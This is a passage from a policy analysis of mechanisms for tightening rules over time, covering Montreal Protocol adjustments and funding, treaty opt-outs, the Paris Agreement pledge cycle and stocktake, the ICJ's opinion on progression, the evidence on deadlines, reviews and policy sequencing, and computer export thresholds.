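The latest scientific assessment dates from 2022, and the next was due at the end of 2026, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The 2022 assessment estimated that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. It also found that HFCs, HCFCs and some CFCs used as feedstock (raw material for making other chemicals) were escaping in larger amounts than expected.

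The feedstock problem began with the London Amendment. The 1987 definition of production made no exception for feedstock, but the amendment excluded any amount "entirely used" for that purpose, on the reasoning that a chemical consumed in a factory never reaches the air. The parties narrowed the scope of the controls at the same meeting that set the first end date for CFCs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that a group of delegates discussed feedstock uses again in November 2025 and could not agree on what to do.

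The parties met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's summary of the meeting mentions 22 decisions but no new adjustment. The parties encouraged but did not require countries to share data on HFC-23, a by-product gas whose measured emissions exceed what governments report. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations, and they postponed a proposal to strengthen licensing and action against illegal trade, without putting either issue to a vote.

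The parties' main decision was to give the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–29, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. The expert panel had estimated a need of $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026), so the package covers 40 to 54 per cent of the estimate. The United States had argued in 2025 that the previous funding round was too high and that the fund's committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it.

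The secretariat described the new package as adequate. If projects are slower than the panel expected, the smaller sum may be enough. If not, developing countries will have grounds to say they cannot meet their HFC targets and will be less willing to accept faster cuts. The treaty's tightening procedure has always depended on this money, and developing countries' response to the next proposal to accelerate the HFC cuts will show how strong that dependence is.

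### Treaties that let a state opt out

Some other treaties also avoid waiting for every state to ratify a change, but they let a state exempt itself by objecting. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, uses a method called tacit acceptance. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to one of its technical annexes, and they must allow at least ten months for objections. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise, it normally takes effect six months after the objection deadline for every party that has not opted out.

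Governments used this method to lower the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 4.5 per cent to 3.5 per cent in 2012 and 0.5 per cent in 2020. Shipowners gain little from an opt-out, because the treaty requires its members' ports to treat ships not bound by a rule no more favourably than ships that are, and most ships have to call at those ports. This gives states a reason to accept changes, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade bans do.

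The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in animals and people. Its parties can add a chemical by consensus or, as a last resort, by a three-quarters vote. A state then has a year to opt out. When it joins, a state may also declare that each addition will bind it only after it ratifies that addition. The treaty began with 12 chemicals, and the parties have added more than 20. India, which made such a declaration, approved seven of the additions in 2020, including some listed in 2009.

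The Montreal Protocol therefore widens its scope more slowly than the Stockholm Convention, but it can bind reluctant states to deeper cuts, while the Stockholm Convention cannot bind them to its additions. The Protocol also contains an opt-out. The 1987 text called for a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and required parties to ban imports of them from non-parties, but it exempted any party that objected to the list. The drafters denied states an opt-out only for chemicals whose control each state had already accepted, which is probably why governments were willing to sign.

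## Successive national pledges: the Paris Agreement

The treaties on ozone, shipping and persistent chemicals set common limits, and states argue about whom they bind. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state chooses its own climate target and agrees to set a stronger one every five years. Almost every country has joined, and most have now filed three pledges. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but nearly all of the drop came before the end of 2021, and the third round of pledges has added very little to it.

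### Which words bind

The parties aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each files a "nationally determined contribution", a pledge that usually contains an emissions target, an end year and planned measures. Articles 4 and 14 set out the cycle of new pledges and collective reviews.

| Article | What it provides | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 4(2) | Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges and pursue measures at home to achieve them | Binding duty to file and to try |
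| 4(9) | Each party "shall communicate" a pledge every five years | Binding |
| 4(3) | Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition" | Many lawyers read it as an expectation until a court ruling in 2025 |
| 4(11) | A party "may at any time" revise its pledge "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition" | Permission |
| 14 | The parties "shall periodically take stock" of collective progress, in 2023 and every five years after that | Binding on the parties as a group, but the result only informs their pledges |

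On the last day of the Paris talks, US officials noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. They insisted on "should", because "shall" would have made the targets binding, and binding targets might have needed the Senate's approval. The conference made the change as a technical correction.

No party has a legal duty to meet its target, and no body can reject a weak target. The UN's climate secretariat publishes every pledge it receives. A committee of experts can open a case when a party fails to submit a pledge, but the parties barred it from considering what a pledge contains, and it cannot impose penalties. If a government stops submitting pledges, its last one applies until the end year it specifies, and after that the country has no target.

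Article 4(11) somewhat resembles the anti-backsliding rule in US appliance law. Most of the lawyers who worked on it think a party remains free to weaken its pledge, because the article only grants a permission. But in 2017, some White House lawyers worried that a court might read it as a ban on lowering the US target. Their worry became one of the arguments for leaving the agreement.

### Three rounds of pledges

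| Round | Filed early or on time | Filed later | Warming by 2100 if parties keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 147 parties by 1 October 2015 (there was no firm deadline) | Nearly all by the end of the Paris conference | 3–3.5°C |
| 2020–21 | 75 by the end of 2020 | About 150 by November 2021 | 2.7°C |
| 2025 | 13 by 10 February 2025 | 64 by the end of September 2025, 167 by 18 November 2026 | 2.6°C |

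The warming figures come from UNEP's Emissions Gap Reports of 2015, 2021 and 2026. The first round had no earlier Paris pledges to improve on. In the second, UNEP found that about half of the new or updated pledges would lead to lower 2030 emissions than the country's previous pledge. Nearly a fifth would not, and the rest were too vague to compare. Together, the new pledges lowered UNEP's projection of 2030 emissions by only about 7.5 per cent.

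The pandemic postponed the 2020 climate conference by a year, which excuses some of the lateness in the second round. In the third round, 182 of the 195 parties missed the deadline without that excuse. By the end of September 2025 the new pledges covered only about 30 per cent of world emissions, according to IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC publishes synthesis of 64 NDCs* (2025). China and the European Union then filed within days of each other, just before that year's conference. By 9 November the share had reached 69 per cent, according to UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers* (2025). Parties seem to treat the annual conference as the real deadline. The count of 167 comes from a draft conference decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

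Counting the parties that strengthened their pledges is harder for the third round, because the new targets are for 2035 and the old ones were for 2030. Almost any 2035 target will set a lower emissions level than the previous 2030 target. A country can therefore show progression by continuing on its existing path, or even by cutting emissions more slowly.

### Pledges, policies and forecasting methods

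UNEP publishes one projection that assumes governments keep their pledges and another that assumes they only continue current policies. Both projections have changed for reasons unrelated to those pledges.

| UNEP report | If parties keep their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7°C | 2.8°C |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

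Where the table gives a range, the lower figure includes pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Projected warming fell by 0.3°C in 2025, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that fall to changes in method. It also warned that the coming US withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C and concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". A year later the projection rose by about 0.1°C, which UNEP attributed to the US exit and revised estimates of past emissions, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

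Climate Action Tracker, a research group, has made its own projections since before the Paris Agreement. In 2015 it expected current policies to lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100, and by 2021 it expected 2.7°C. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) again projects 2.7°C. The group had lowered its estimate to 2.6°C in between, then raised it again mostly because of updated data. It says climate action has stalled for five years in a row, with advances in some countries offset by retreats in others.

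The group projects 2.6°C of warming if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The latest pledges did not change that figure, which is only 0.1°C below the projection for current policies. Some targets are so weak that a country will beat them without doing anything new, and in those cases the group uses the lower emissions it expects from existing policy. Together, the near-term pledges add little to what governments are already doing. Including long-term promises, such as reaching net zero emissions by mid-century, lowers the projection to 2.1°C. Most of the projected reduction in warming therefore depends on promises that today's governments will not have to carry out.

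The UN secretariat has also changed its estimates for 2035. In November 2025 it expected emissions to be about 12 per cent below their 2019 level, as Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025) reported. In October 2026 it expected a cut of only 6 per cent, or 9 per cent if countries also meet their conditional targets. According to the news agency report in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), the 2025 estimates still counted the United States, and the first of them used modelling to fill in many missing pledges. The smaller cut therefore does not mean that governments halved their ambition in a year.

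Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives UNEP's estimate as a cut of 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. This sounds more encouraging because it is measured from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019. At the cautious end, both estimates imply emissions of roughly 52 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2035, compared with 58.4 billion in 2025.

### How Brazil's target weakened without changing

In its first pledge, Brazil said it would cut emissions to 37 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and gave 43 per cent as an indicative figure for 2030. In December 2020, under President Jair Bolsonaro, it confirmed the 43 per cent figure as a firm commitment, which nominally strengthened the pledge.

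Between the two filings, however, Brazil had raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to about 2.8 billion. A 43 per cent cut from the old figure would have left 1.2 billion tonnes in 2030, while the same cut from the new figure left 1.6 billion, about a third more. The revision was proper, since countries are supposed to improve their inventories, but Brazil would have had to raise the percentage to keep its original promise.

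Brazil raised its target to a 50 per cent cut in 2022. By then the government had again revised its estimate of 2005 emissions, to about 2.6 billion tonnes, so the new target allowed 1.3 billion, still more than the original. The government returned to 1.2 billion only in 2023, after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had replaced Bolsonaro, in its third revision in eight years. Critics at home and abroad had pointed out the problem within days of the 2020 filing, but no international body had the power to send the pledge back.

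China's 2035 target leaves room for higher emissions in another way. In 2025 China promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak, but did not give the year or level of that peak. A higher peak would let China emit more in 2035 and still meet the target.

### The 2023 stocktake

The stocktake supplies the evidence for the next round of pledges. The first stocktake ran for two years and ended at the Dubai conference in December 2023. The parties agreed that they were not on track to meet the agreement's goals, and recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C required cutting emissions to 43 per cent below their 2019 level by 2030 and 60 per cent below by 2035. They called on one another to help triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, double the rate of improvement in energy efficiency by the same year, and move away from fossil fuels in energy systems. They also encouraged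 every party to make its next target cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases.

Of the parties covered in UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), 88 per cent said the stocktake had informed their new pledges. The pledges changed mainly in scope. The share of those parties with economy-wide targets rose from 81 to 89 per cent. China's new target was its first to cover all greenhouse gases across the economy; its earlier targets dealt mainly with carbon dioxide.

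The UN now expects a 6 per cent cut by 2035, a tenth of the 60 per cent that the stocktake called for. The parties had agreed on the total, but Article 14 leaves each of them to decide "in a nationally determined manner" how to respond, and nobody divided the remaining 54 percentage points among them. The request to widen the scope of targets was probably easier to meet, since a government can do that without closing a power plant.

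### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the agreement twice. The first exit took effect in November 2020, and President Biden reversed it within months. In December 2024, a few weeks before leaving office, his administration filed a pledge to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent from their 2005 level by 2035. Donald Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. Unlike the air conditioner standard that the Clinton administration published in its last days, Biden's pledge did not last, because a country can leave the agreement on a year's notice and its pledge ends when it leaves.

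A state loses very little by leaving the Paris Agreement, which has no penalty comparable to the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties. UNEP estimates that the change in US policy will add about 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century. Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of removing the US targets at 0.06 to 0.07°C. No other party has followed the United States out, in either 2020 or 2026, which supporters of the agreement can fairly cite in its favor. But a government that wants to do less has little reason to leave, since it can stay in and file a weak pledge.

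### The International Court of Justice on progression

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court treated filing a pledge as a duty that a state either meets or breaks. It judged the content of a pledge by a softer test, whether the state had acted with due diligence, but called that standard "stringent".

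The court also read the word "will" in Article 4(3) as prescriptive, so a state's pledges "must become more demanding over time". It held that states have only limited discretion over what they pledge, and that their pledges together must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. States must also make their best efforts to achieve what they have pledged, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). How much a state must do depends partly on its past emissions and its level of development.

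This turns what many lawyers had called an expectation into a legal duty, at least in the court's view. Applying that duty to a single country is much harder, because the pledges fall short collectively and each government can blame the others. The legal scholar Rajamani argues that "national determination is still dominant" and may dilute the practical effect of the court's reading. An advisory opinion is also not directly binding. It will most likely be used in national courts, where a judge could ask a government to explain a target like Brazil's in 2020.

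The court also found that states have climate duties under customary law and human rights law whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. So in principle the United States still has some climate obligations after withdrawing, though no court can enforce them.

Most parties filed their third pledge after the opinion came out, and the total barely improved. This is only weak evidence that the opinion had little effect, since many governments had largely settled their targets by July 2025. The pledges due in 2030 will be a fairer test.

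### The 2026 conference

At their annual conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 (COP31), the parties ran two days over time and failed to adopt the main political text, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Accounts differ on who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group of parties blocking any mention of fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network critical of rich countries, blames the EU for threatening to walk out.

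The collapse probably did less damage to the pledge cycle than the headlines suggested, because the draft of 19 November would not have obliged anyone to strengthen a pledge. It would have urged the remaining parties to file their pledges and everyone to "strive to overachieve" their existing targets. The parties agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

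Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties reached no consensus in Antalya on further guidance about the features of pledges, meaning what every pledge should contain. This failure drew less notice but matters more for the design of the cycle. Common rules on baselines, for instance, could make a case like Brazil's easier to spot and harder to defend. The parties had already put the question off in 2018 and 2024, and it now moves automatically to the next session's agenda. Because the climate talks have never adopted a rule for voting on such matters, a few determined governments can block the guidance indefinitely.

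### Public pressure or cheap solar power

Defenders of the Paris cycle argue that it works through embarrassment and domestic politics rather than compulsion. Every five years a government has to publish a target that rivals, voters and journalists can compare with the last one. Ministries have to collect data and draw up plans, campaigners get a date to organise around, and courts can then hold the government to what it signed.

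The clearest example is Germany, where the Constitutional Court in 2021 struck down part of the national climate law for leaving too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030, relying on the Paris temperature limit. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55 per cent cut to 65 per cent. Even there, the Paris pledge cycle was only one influence, because the EU had raised its own target a few months earlier and a federal election was approaching.

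Officials credit the agreement with much more. UNEP believes it has played a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The draft Antalya text highlights a fall in projected warming from "more than 4°C" before Paris to about 2.6°C now. That comparison is generous because it sets a pessimistic forecast without the agreement against one in which every government keeps its promises. Climate Action Tracker's figures for current policies show a smaller but still large fall, from 3.6°C to 2.7°C.

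The rival explanation is that clean energy became cheap. The cost of solar power fell by more than half between 2010 and 2015, before any Paris pledge took effect, and kept falling. Since 2015, solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Two of the largest emitters met clean-energy pledges early. In 2024, China reached its 2030 target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, and in 2025, India reached its 2030 target of half its generating capacity from non-fossil sources. Targets met five or six years early did not drive that construction. Perhaps the pledges gave investors some early confidence, but governments seem mostly to have promised what they already expected.

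Governments helped make clean energy cheap, above all through German and Chinese subsidies for solar power. Much of that support began well before 2015, so although it counts in favour of climate policy, it is not evidence that the pledge cycle works. The same caution applies to UNEP's finding that climate policies have had real effects on emissions.

Both explanations fit the slowdown in world emissions growth, from about 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, but neither fits the later timing well. If successive pledges were driving the improvement, the third round should have brought more of it, but it brought hardly any. If cheap technology were enough on its own, the projections should have kept falling after 2021, because deployment kept breaking records. Instead, they stalled as energy demand rose, countries built new fossil fuel plants and mines,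 and some governments dropped their climate policies.

In 2025 the United States was still legally a party to the agreement, with an ambitious pledge on file and access to the same cheap technology as other countries. Yet its emissions rose that year by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, because electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. One year is weak evidence, but neither the pledge nor the price of solar panels stopped the government from promoting coal. The pledge cycle has reliably produced new pledges, though usually late, but falling costs probably explain more of the progress since 2015.

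## Whether the mechanism or the circumstances caused the tightening

Almost every rule that tightened under an escalation mechanism had some other reason to tighten. Solar panels became cheap in the same years that countries were filing climate pledges, and chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs while the parties to the Montreal Protocol were voting to phase CFCs out. The argument that the mechanism itself made a difference has four premises.

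- It puts an old rule back in front of officials who would otherwise leave it alone.
- It produces evidence that the rule is too weak.
- It lowers the number of people who must agree to a change.
- It changes the default outcome, so that delay stops helping those who want a weak rule.

Officials can also reopen a rule, study it and loosen it. Most of these premises therefore show only that rules become easier to change. Tightening also requires something else, such as a ban on weakening the rules or evidence that consistently supports stricter ones.

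### Deadlines and the agenda

Most of the quantitative evidence on deadlines comes from US agencies. Congress can set a hard deadline or a non-binding timetable. If it names no date, an agency only has to act "within a reasonable time", as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines speed agencies up, but only modestly. It studied the pace and procedure of agency decisions, not whether the resulting rules were stricter.

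Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, studied the rules with statutory deadlines that appeared in the federal government's published agenda between 1995 and 2012. They found that agencies regularly missed the deadlines and never issued some of the rules. They treat this as a management problem, in which an agency with limited staff takes up the tasks that are politically feasible. Mastrodimos (2023) cites a count of more than 1,400 missed statutory deadlines, but the miss rate also depends on how many deadlines agencies met. A lawsuit can add pressure. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a case in which the EPA was six years late with a rule, and the court called the delay "egregious" and set new dates.

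Deadlines also have drawbacks. Gersen and O'Connell point out that deadlines pull staff away from other work, and that agencies working to a deadline more often issue "interim final" rules, which can take effect before the public has commented.

In a treaty, a shared date can also let governments respond to one another. Rowan's *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (2025) compared the climate targets that 112 countries set for the Paris conference with those they set by the Glasgow conference of 2021. Seventy-three countries strengthened their target, nine kept it and 30 weakened it. Countries set stronger new targets when their closest political partners, those that belong to many of the same international organisations, had set strong targets in 2015. Trade partners' targets seemed to matter too, but that effect faded once Rowan accounted for political ties.

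This is good evidence that governments watch each other, but weaker evidence that the five-year cycle had an effect, because every country in the sample was subject to it. Countries that belong to the same organisations also tend to resemble each other, and Rowan could adjust for only some of the similarities. The weak round of pledges in 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that strong pledges encourage other strong pledges.

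### What reviews find

*Environmental Regulation Going Retro* (Wiener and Ribeiro, 2016) reports that fewer than half of the official forecasts that researchers have checked came within 25 per cent of the actual result. The errors went in both directions, but two common causes make a rule look more expensive than it turns out to be: industry overstated its costs, and analysts assumed that technology would not improve. Regulators who review a rule can therefore find that a stricter one is affordable.

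Reviews have seldom changed much. In 2011 and 2012, President Obama ordered agencies to review their existing rules, and they reviewed several hundred. But according to a 2014 appraisal by the economist Joseph Aldy, which Wiener and Ribeiro cite, very few of the administration's new rules were revisions prompted by a review. Agencies had little reason to make reviews a priority, since Congress and the president were demanding new policies and a review could discredit an agency's own earlier analysis.

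The reviews that did lead to changes mostly cut costs. Obama ordered agencies to look for rules that were "insufficient" as well as burdensome, but Wiener and Ribeiro observe that the emphasis has been on savings, which the White House put at $28 billion over five years. Reviewers tend to find what officials ask them to look for. US air quality reviews cover only whether a pollution level is safe, and most have kept the limit the same or lowered it.

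### Who must agree, and what happens if nobody does

The best evidence on how the number of people who must agree affects tightening comes from the Montreal Protocol's 1990 London meeting. The adjustment adopted there applied sooner, and to more countries, than the amendment, which needed ratification.

Governments also choose policies to avoid vetoes. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) notes that an EU carbon tax would have needed every member state's consent, and that this was decisive in the EU's choice of emissions trading instead. In Germany, the economics ministry, which tended to protect established energy companies, drafted the renewable energy bills until 2002, when the environment minister took over. Removing a veto also makes it easier to loosen rules, as when the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to relax the HCFC rules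 in 2018.

The evidence on defaults comes mostly from individual cases. The most persuasive is the US air conditioner standard, which survived because of the ban on weakening. California's legislature has several times changed the default by writing its agencies' climate rules into statute, so that a later administration cannot undo them without a new law.

### Did governments already intend to tighten?

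Governments may write strong clauses mainly where they already expect to tighten, so the clause may only be a sign of their intentions. Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to attach deadlines to more important rules and aims most of them at a handful of agencies. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) starts from the fact that a party controlling both Congress and the presidency will eventually lose one of them, and any broad powers it has given to agencies may then help its opponents. A deadline is one defence because it gets the rules written while the party's allies still run the agencies, but those agencies might have acted quickly without one.

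A simple comparison of rules with and without deadlines could also understate how much the deadlines help, because important rules probably take longer to write.

Treaties raise the same difficulty. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who has studied random samples of treaties, finds that states are more likely to include a time limit or a renegotiation clause when they are uncertain how an agreement's benefits will turn out. Treaties with such clauses therefore differ from other treaties before anyone uses the clauses. Her finding explains why states want flexibility, but it does not show whether they later use it to tighten the rules.

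Prior intentions cannot explain the air conditioner case, in which the government in office wanted a weaker standard. They also fail to explain the US drinking water case. Congress presumably expected stricter limits when it combined regular reviews with a ban on weakening, but the reviews produced almost no stricter limits. This result counts equally against the view that a strong clause is enough.

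### Did cheaper substitutes do the work?

In clean energy, targets tightened largely because countries were already making progress. Until about 2020, most national targets for emissions and renewable electricity required only that past trends continue, and some countries had already met their targets when they set them. Many of the newer targets, especially those for 2050, go well beyond past trends, but it is too early to know whether governments will act on them.

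The availability of a substitute does not by itself change a rule, though. The EPA left most US industrial wastewater limits unchanged for decades, although treatment technology presumably improved in that time. Cheap LED lamps led to stricter EU rules on mercury partly because the Commission could tighten the rules just by declining to renew an exemption.

Rules can help create substitutes, as some delegates in London believed the CFC deadlines had done. Falling costs are therefore not always a separate explanation for the tightening.

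### Does a promised review postpone the hard decision?

A legislature can avoid a difficult vote by promising to revisit the question later. The parties to the Paris Agreement have repeatedly done this with guidance on the content of pledges.

Whether a promised review does any harm depends on what the legislature or conference would have done without it. If the Montreal Protocol had lacked a review clause, negotiators in 1987 would probably not have agreed to phase out CFCs completely, because substitutes were not ready. They would more likely have agreed to the same 50 per cent cut without an easy way to deepen it, or to no treaty. The review helped to secure the first rule in that case, as did the mid-term evaluation that the EPA promised US carmakers. The objection to promised reviews is more persuasive where a majority already supports the stricter rule and the review gives it an excuse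 to wait. It is hard to say how common this is, because nobody records the votes that a promised review prevented.

### Policy sequencing

Economists and political scientists have a rival explanation called policy sequencing, in which early measures change the circumstances and make stricter ones possible. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) set it out for climate policy in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*. Their 2017 working paper describes four barriers to strict rules: high costs, opposition from those who would lose money, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will take advantage. An imperfect early policy can make a stricter one possible by lowering one of these barriers. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) recommends that early climate policy concentrate on creating organised supporters, because the first steps have few.

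Germany is one of the main examples. In 2000, German solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. The government guaranteed producers a fixed price, costs fell steeply, and new investors and manufacturers lobbied for the policy. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20 to 30 per cent, then set a target of at least 80 per cent for 2050. When the surcharge on electricity bills rose from €35.9 to €52.7 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013, the government redesigned the subsidy but kept expanding renewables. It also limited opposition by exempting more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from some or all of the surcharge.

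Sequencing and the clause-based account differ on when rules should tighten. If the clause matters most, rules should tighten when it falls due, and similar rules without a clause should lag behind. If sequencing is right, rules should tighten once costs have fallen and supporters have organised, with or without a clause, and a review held before then should achieve little.

California's renewable electricity target fits the sequencing explanation better. The state raised the target from 20 to 33 per cent and then, in 2015, to 50 per cent. The legislature made the 2015 increase by passing an ordinary law, so it did not need an escalation mechanism. By then California had a large clean-energy industry, which had already helped to defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's climate rules.

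The European Union's car rules allow a sharper test because the review clause stayed much the same while circumstances changed. The Commission proposed a tighter target in 2021 and a weaker one in 2025, after market conditions had worsened for carmakers. The reversal seems to have resulted from those changed circumstances rather than from the existence of a review clause. At the London ozone meeting, the two decisions were made in the same circumstances but under different procedures. The difference in how quickly the ozone controls applied, and to whom, was therefore due to procedure rather than sequencing.

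### How well sequencing has been tested

*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) describes sequencing before 2022 as an "influential narrative without much evidence" beyond case studies and selected policies. The working paper behind that article examined 15 countries that had adopted a national carbon price by 2020. In 12 of them, carbon pricing tended to come after all seven other types of climate policy, such as subsidies and regulation. Countries that had used more kinds of policy also tended to start with a higher carbon price, though this result was less robust.

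The order alone is weak evidence that early policies help later ones, because governments would produce the same order if they simply adopted popular policies first and unpopular ones last. A government that already plans a carbon price may also adopt subsidies to prepare for it. The link between the number of earlier policies and the adoption of a carbon price weakened when Linsenmeier and colleagues controlled for other national characteristics, and they do not claim that the link is necessarily causal. The sample of 15 countries is also effectively smaller, because five of them (Germany, Spain, France, Italy and the United Kingdom) got their carbon price from a single EU decision in 2003. Incomplete data also kept out pioneers such as Finland, Norway and Sweden.

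*Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares two strategies in a model of the United States. The strategy that began with subsidies still needed penalties later, and these were about as large as in a strategy that used penalties from the start and reached the same long-term result. Making technology cheaper first may therefore not reduce the penalties needed later. Those penalties could still be easier to adopt if subsidies have built enough political support, but an energy model cannot show that.

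An early policy can also create supporters who resist replacing it with a stricter one. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy industry opposes replacing its subsidies with a stricter carbon price, a change that would threaten its business.

### What a convincing comparison would need

Pahle and colleagues say that supporting their theory requires showing that a barrier existed, explaining how an earlier policy lowered it, and showing that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do rigorously. Anyone who credits an escalation mechanism with tightening rules should meet a similar standard.

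To tell whether the mechanism or the circumstances caused the tightening, researchers would need to compare rules with and without a mechanism that started with similar costs, danger and political support. They would have to include mechanisms that nobody used, which success stories leave out, and follow all the rules for ten or twenty years. They would also need to measure stringency in units that governments cannot redefine. *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet* discusses India's 2035 climate pledge, which raises all three of the country's numerical targets, and warns that a pledge can meet the Paris Agreement's wording on progression while loosening the actual limit on emissions.

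No existing study compares review clauses across many rules and also measures stringency. The work on US deadlines covers many rules but measures speed, while the work on carbon pricing measures stringency but does not compare review clauses. *Which drives what?*, by Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas, reports that even within climate policy, few researchers have tried to measure how targets, carbon prices and falling emissions affect one another. The paper proposes a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict another. The test can show which change came first, but it can mislead when governments act on their expectations. A country that expects its emissions to fall may announce a target first, and the target will then appear to have caused the fall.

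A better test would use mechanisms that lawmakers imposed on many rules at once, without picking out the rules most likely to tighten. US appliance standards look promising. In 2007 Congress placed every product in the programme under the same six-year review, so each due date depends mainly on when the Department of Energy last acted on that product rather than on how fast its technology is improving. A researcher could check whether standards tighten more often as the due date approaches than at other points in the cycle. The department has missed so many of these dates that the effect might be hard to detect. The result would also apply only to reviews backed by a ban on weakening, since the programme bans weakening any of its standards.

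## Numbers an agency may change: the case of computer export controls

Many laws depend on a number that will go out of date, and passing a new law to update it is slow. A legislature can instead delegate the authority to change the number to an agency or a president. Agencies have technical staff and can act within months. Delegation also spares legislators a vote on a figure that few of them understand. US presidents used such a power to revise the limits on computer exports seven times between 1993 and 2002, loosening the controls each time.

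### What a legislature can hand over

The US Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates a decision. The Supreme Court set this test in 1928, when it upheld a law that let the president raise or lower customs duties by up to half to equalise production costs at home and abroad. An importer had objected to paying six cents a pound on a chemical instead of four. The Court has used the test to strike down a delegation only twice, both times in 1935. In 2025 it rejected an argument that Congress had to cap the amount an agency could raise for telephone subsidies.

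For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told them to decide the meaning themselves. It added that Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, in which case judges check only that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. An express power to change a number should therefore hold up fairly well in court. An agency would have a weaker case for changing what the number measures if the statute names the measure.

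Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can let the Commission supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that political choices must stay with the legislature. The law can also let the European Parliament or the Council revoke the power, or block a particular act by objecting within a set period. Either step requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If the law provides for objections and neither body objects in time, the Commission's act takes effect. The Commission used delegated power to end the mercury exemption for most lamps, and it has a similar power over the compute threshold in the EU's AI law.

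### Threshold drift

Regulators usually update a pollution limit by lowering it, as the EPA did for fine particles, but they usually raise a limit on computing power because computers keep getting faster. A limit fixed at a certain speed covers only rare machines at first and ordinary ones a few years later, though nobody has changed the rule. This is called threshold drift, and raising the limit corrects it by covering fewer machines.

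Drift also changes who gains from delay. Employers keep a lenient limit when OSHA does nothing, but the scope of a limit on computing power widens every year that nobody updates it, so the regulated firms are the ones asking for a revision.

### Seven increases

The United States restricted computer exports because fast machines help design nuclear weapons and aircraft and break codes. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licences, and the president could revise the controls. The Act expired more than once, but presidents kept its rules in force under emergency powers. Commerce used a formula to rate each computer's "composite theoretical performance" in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

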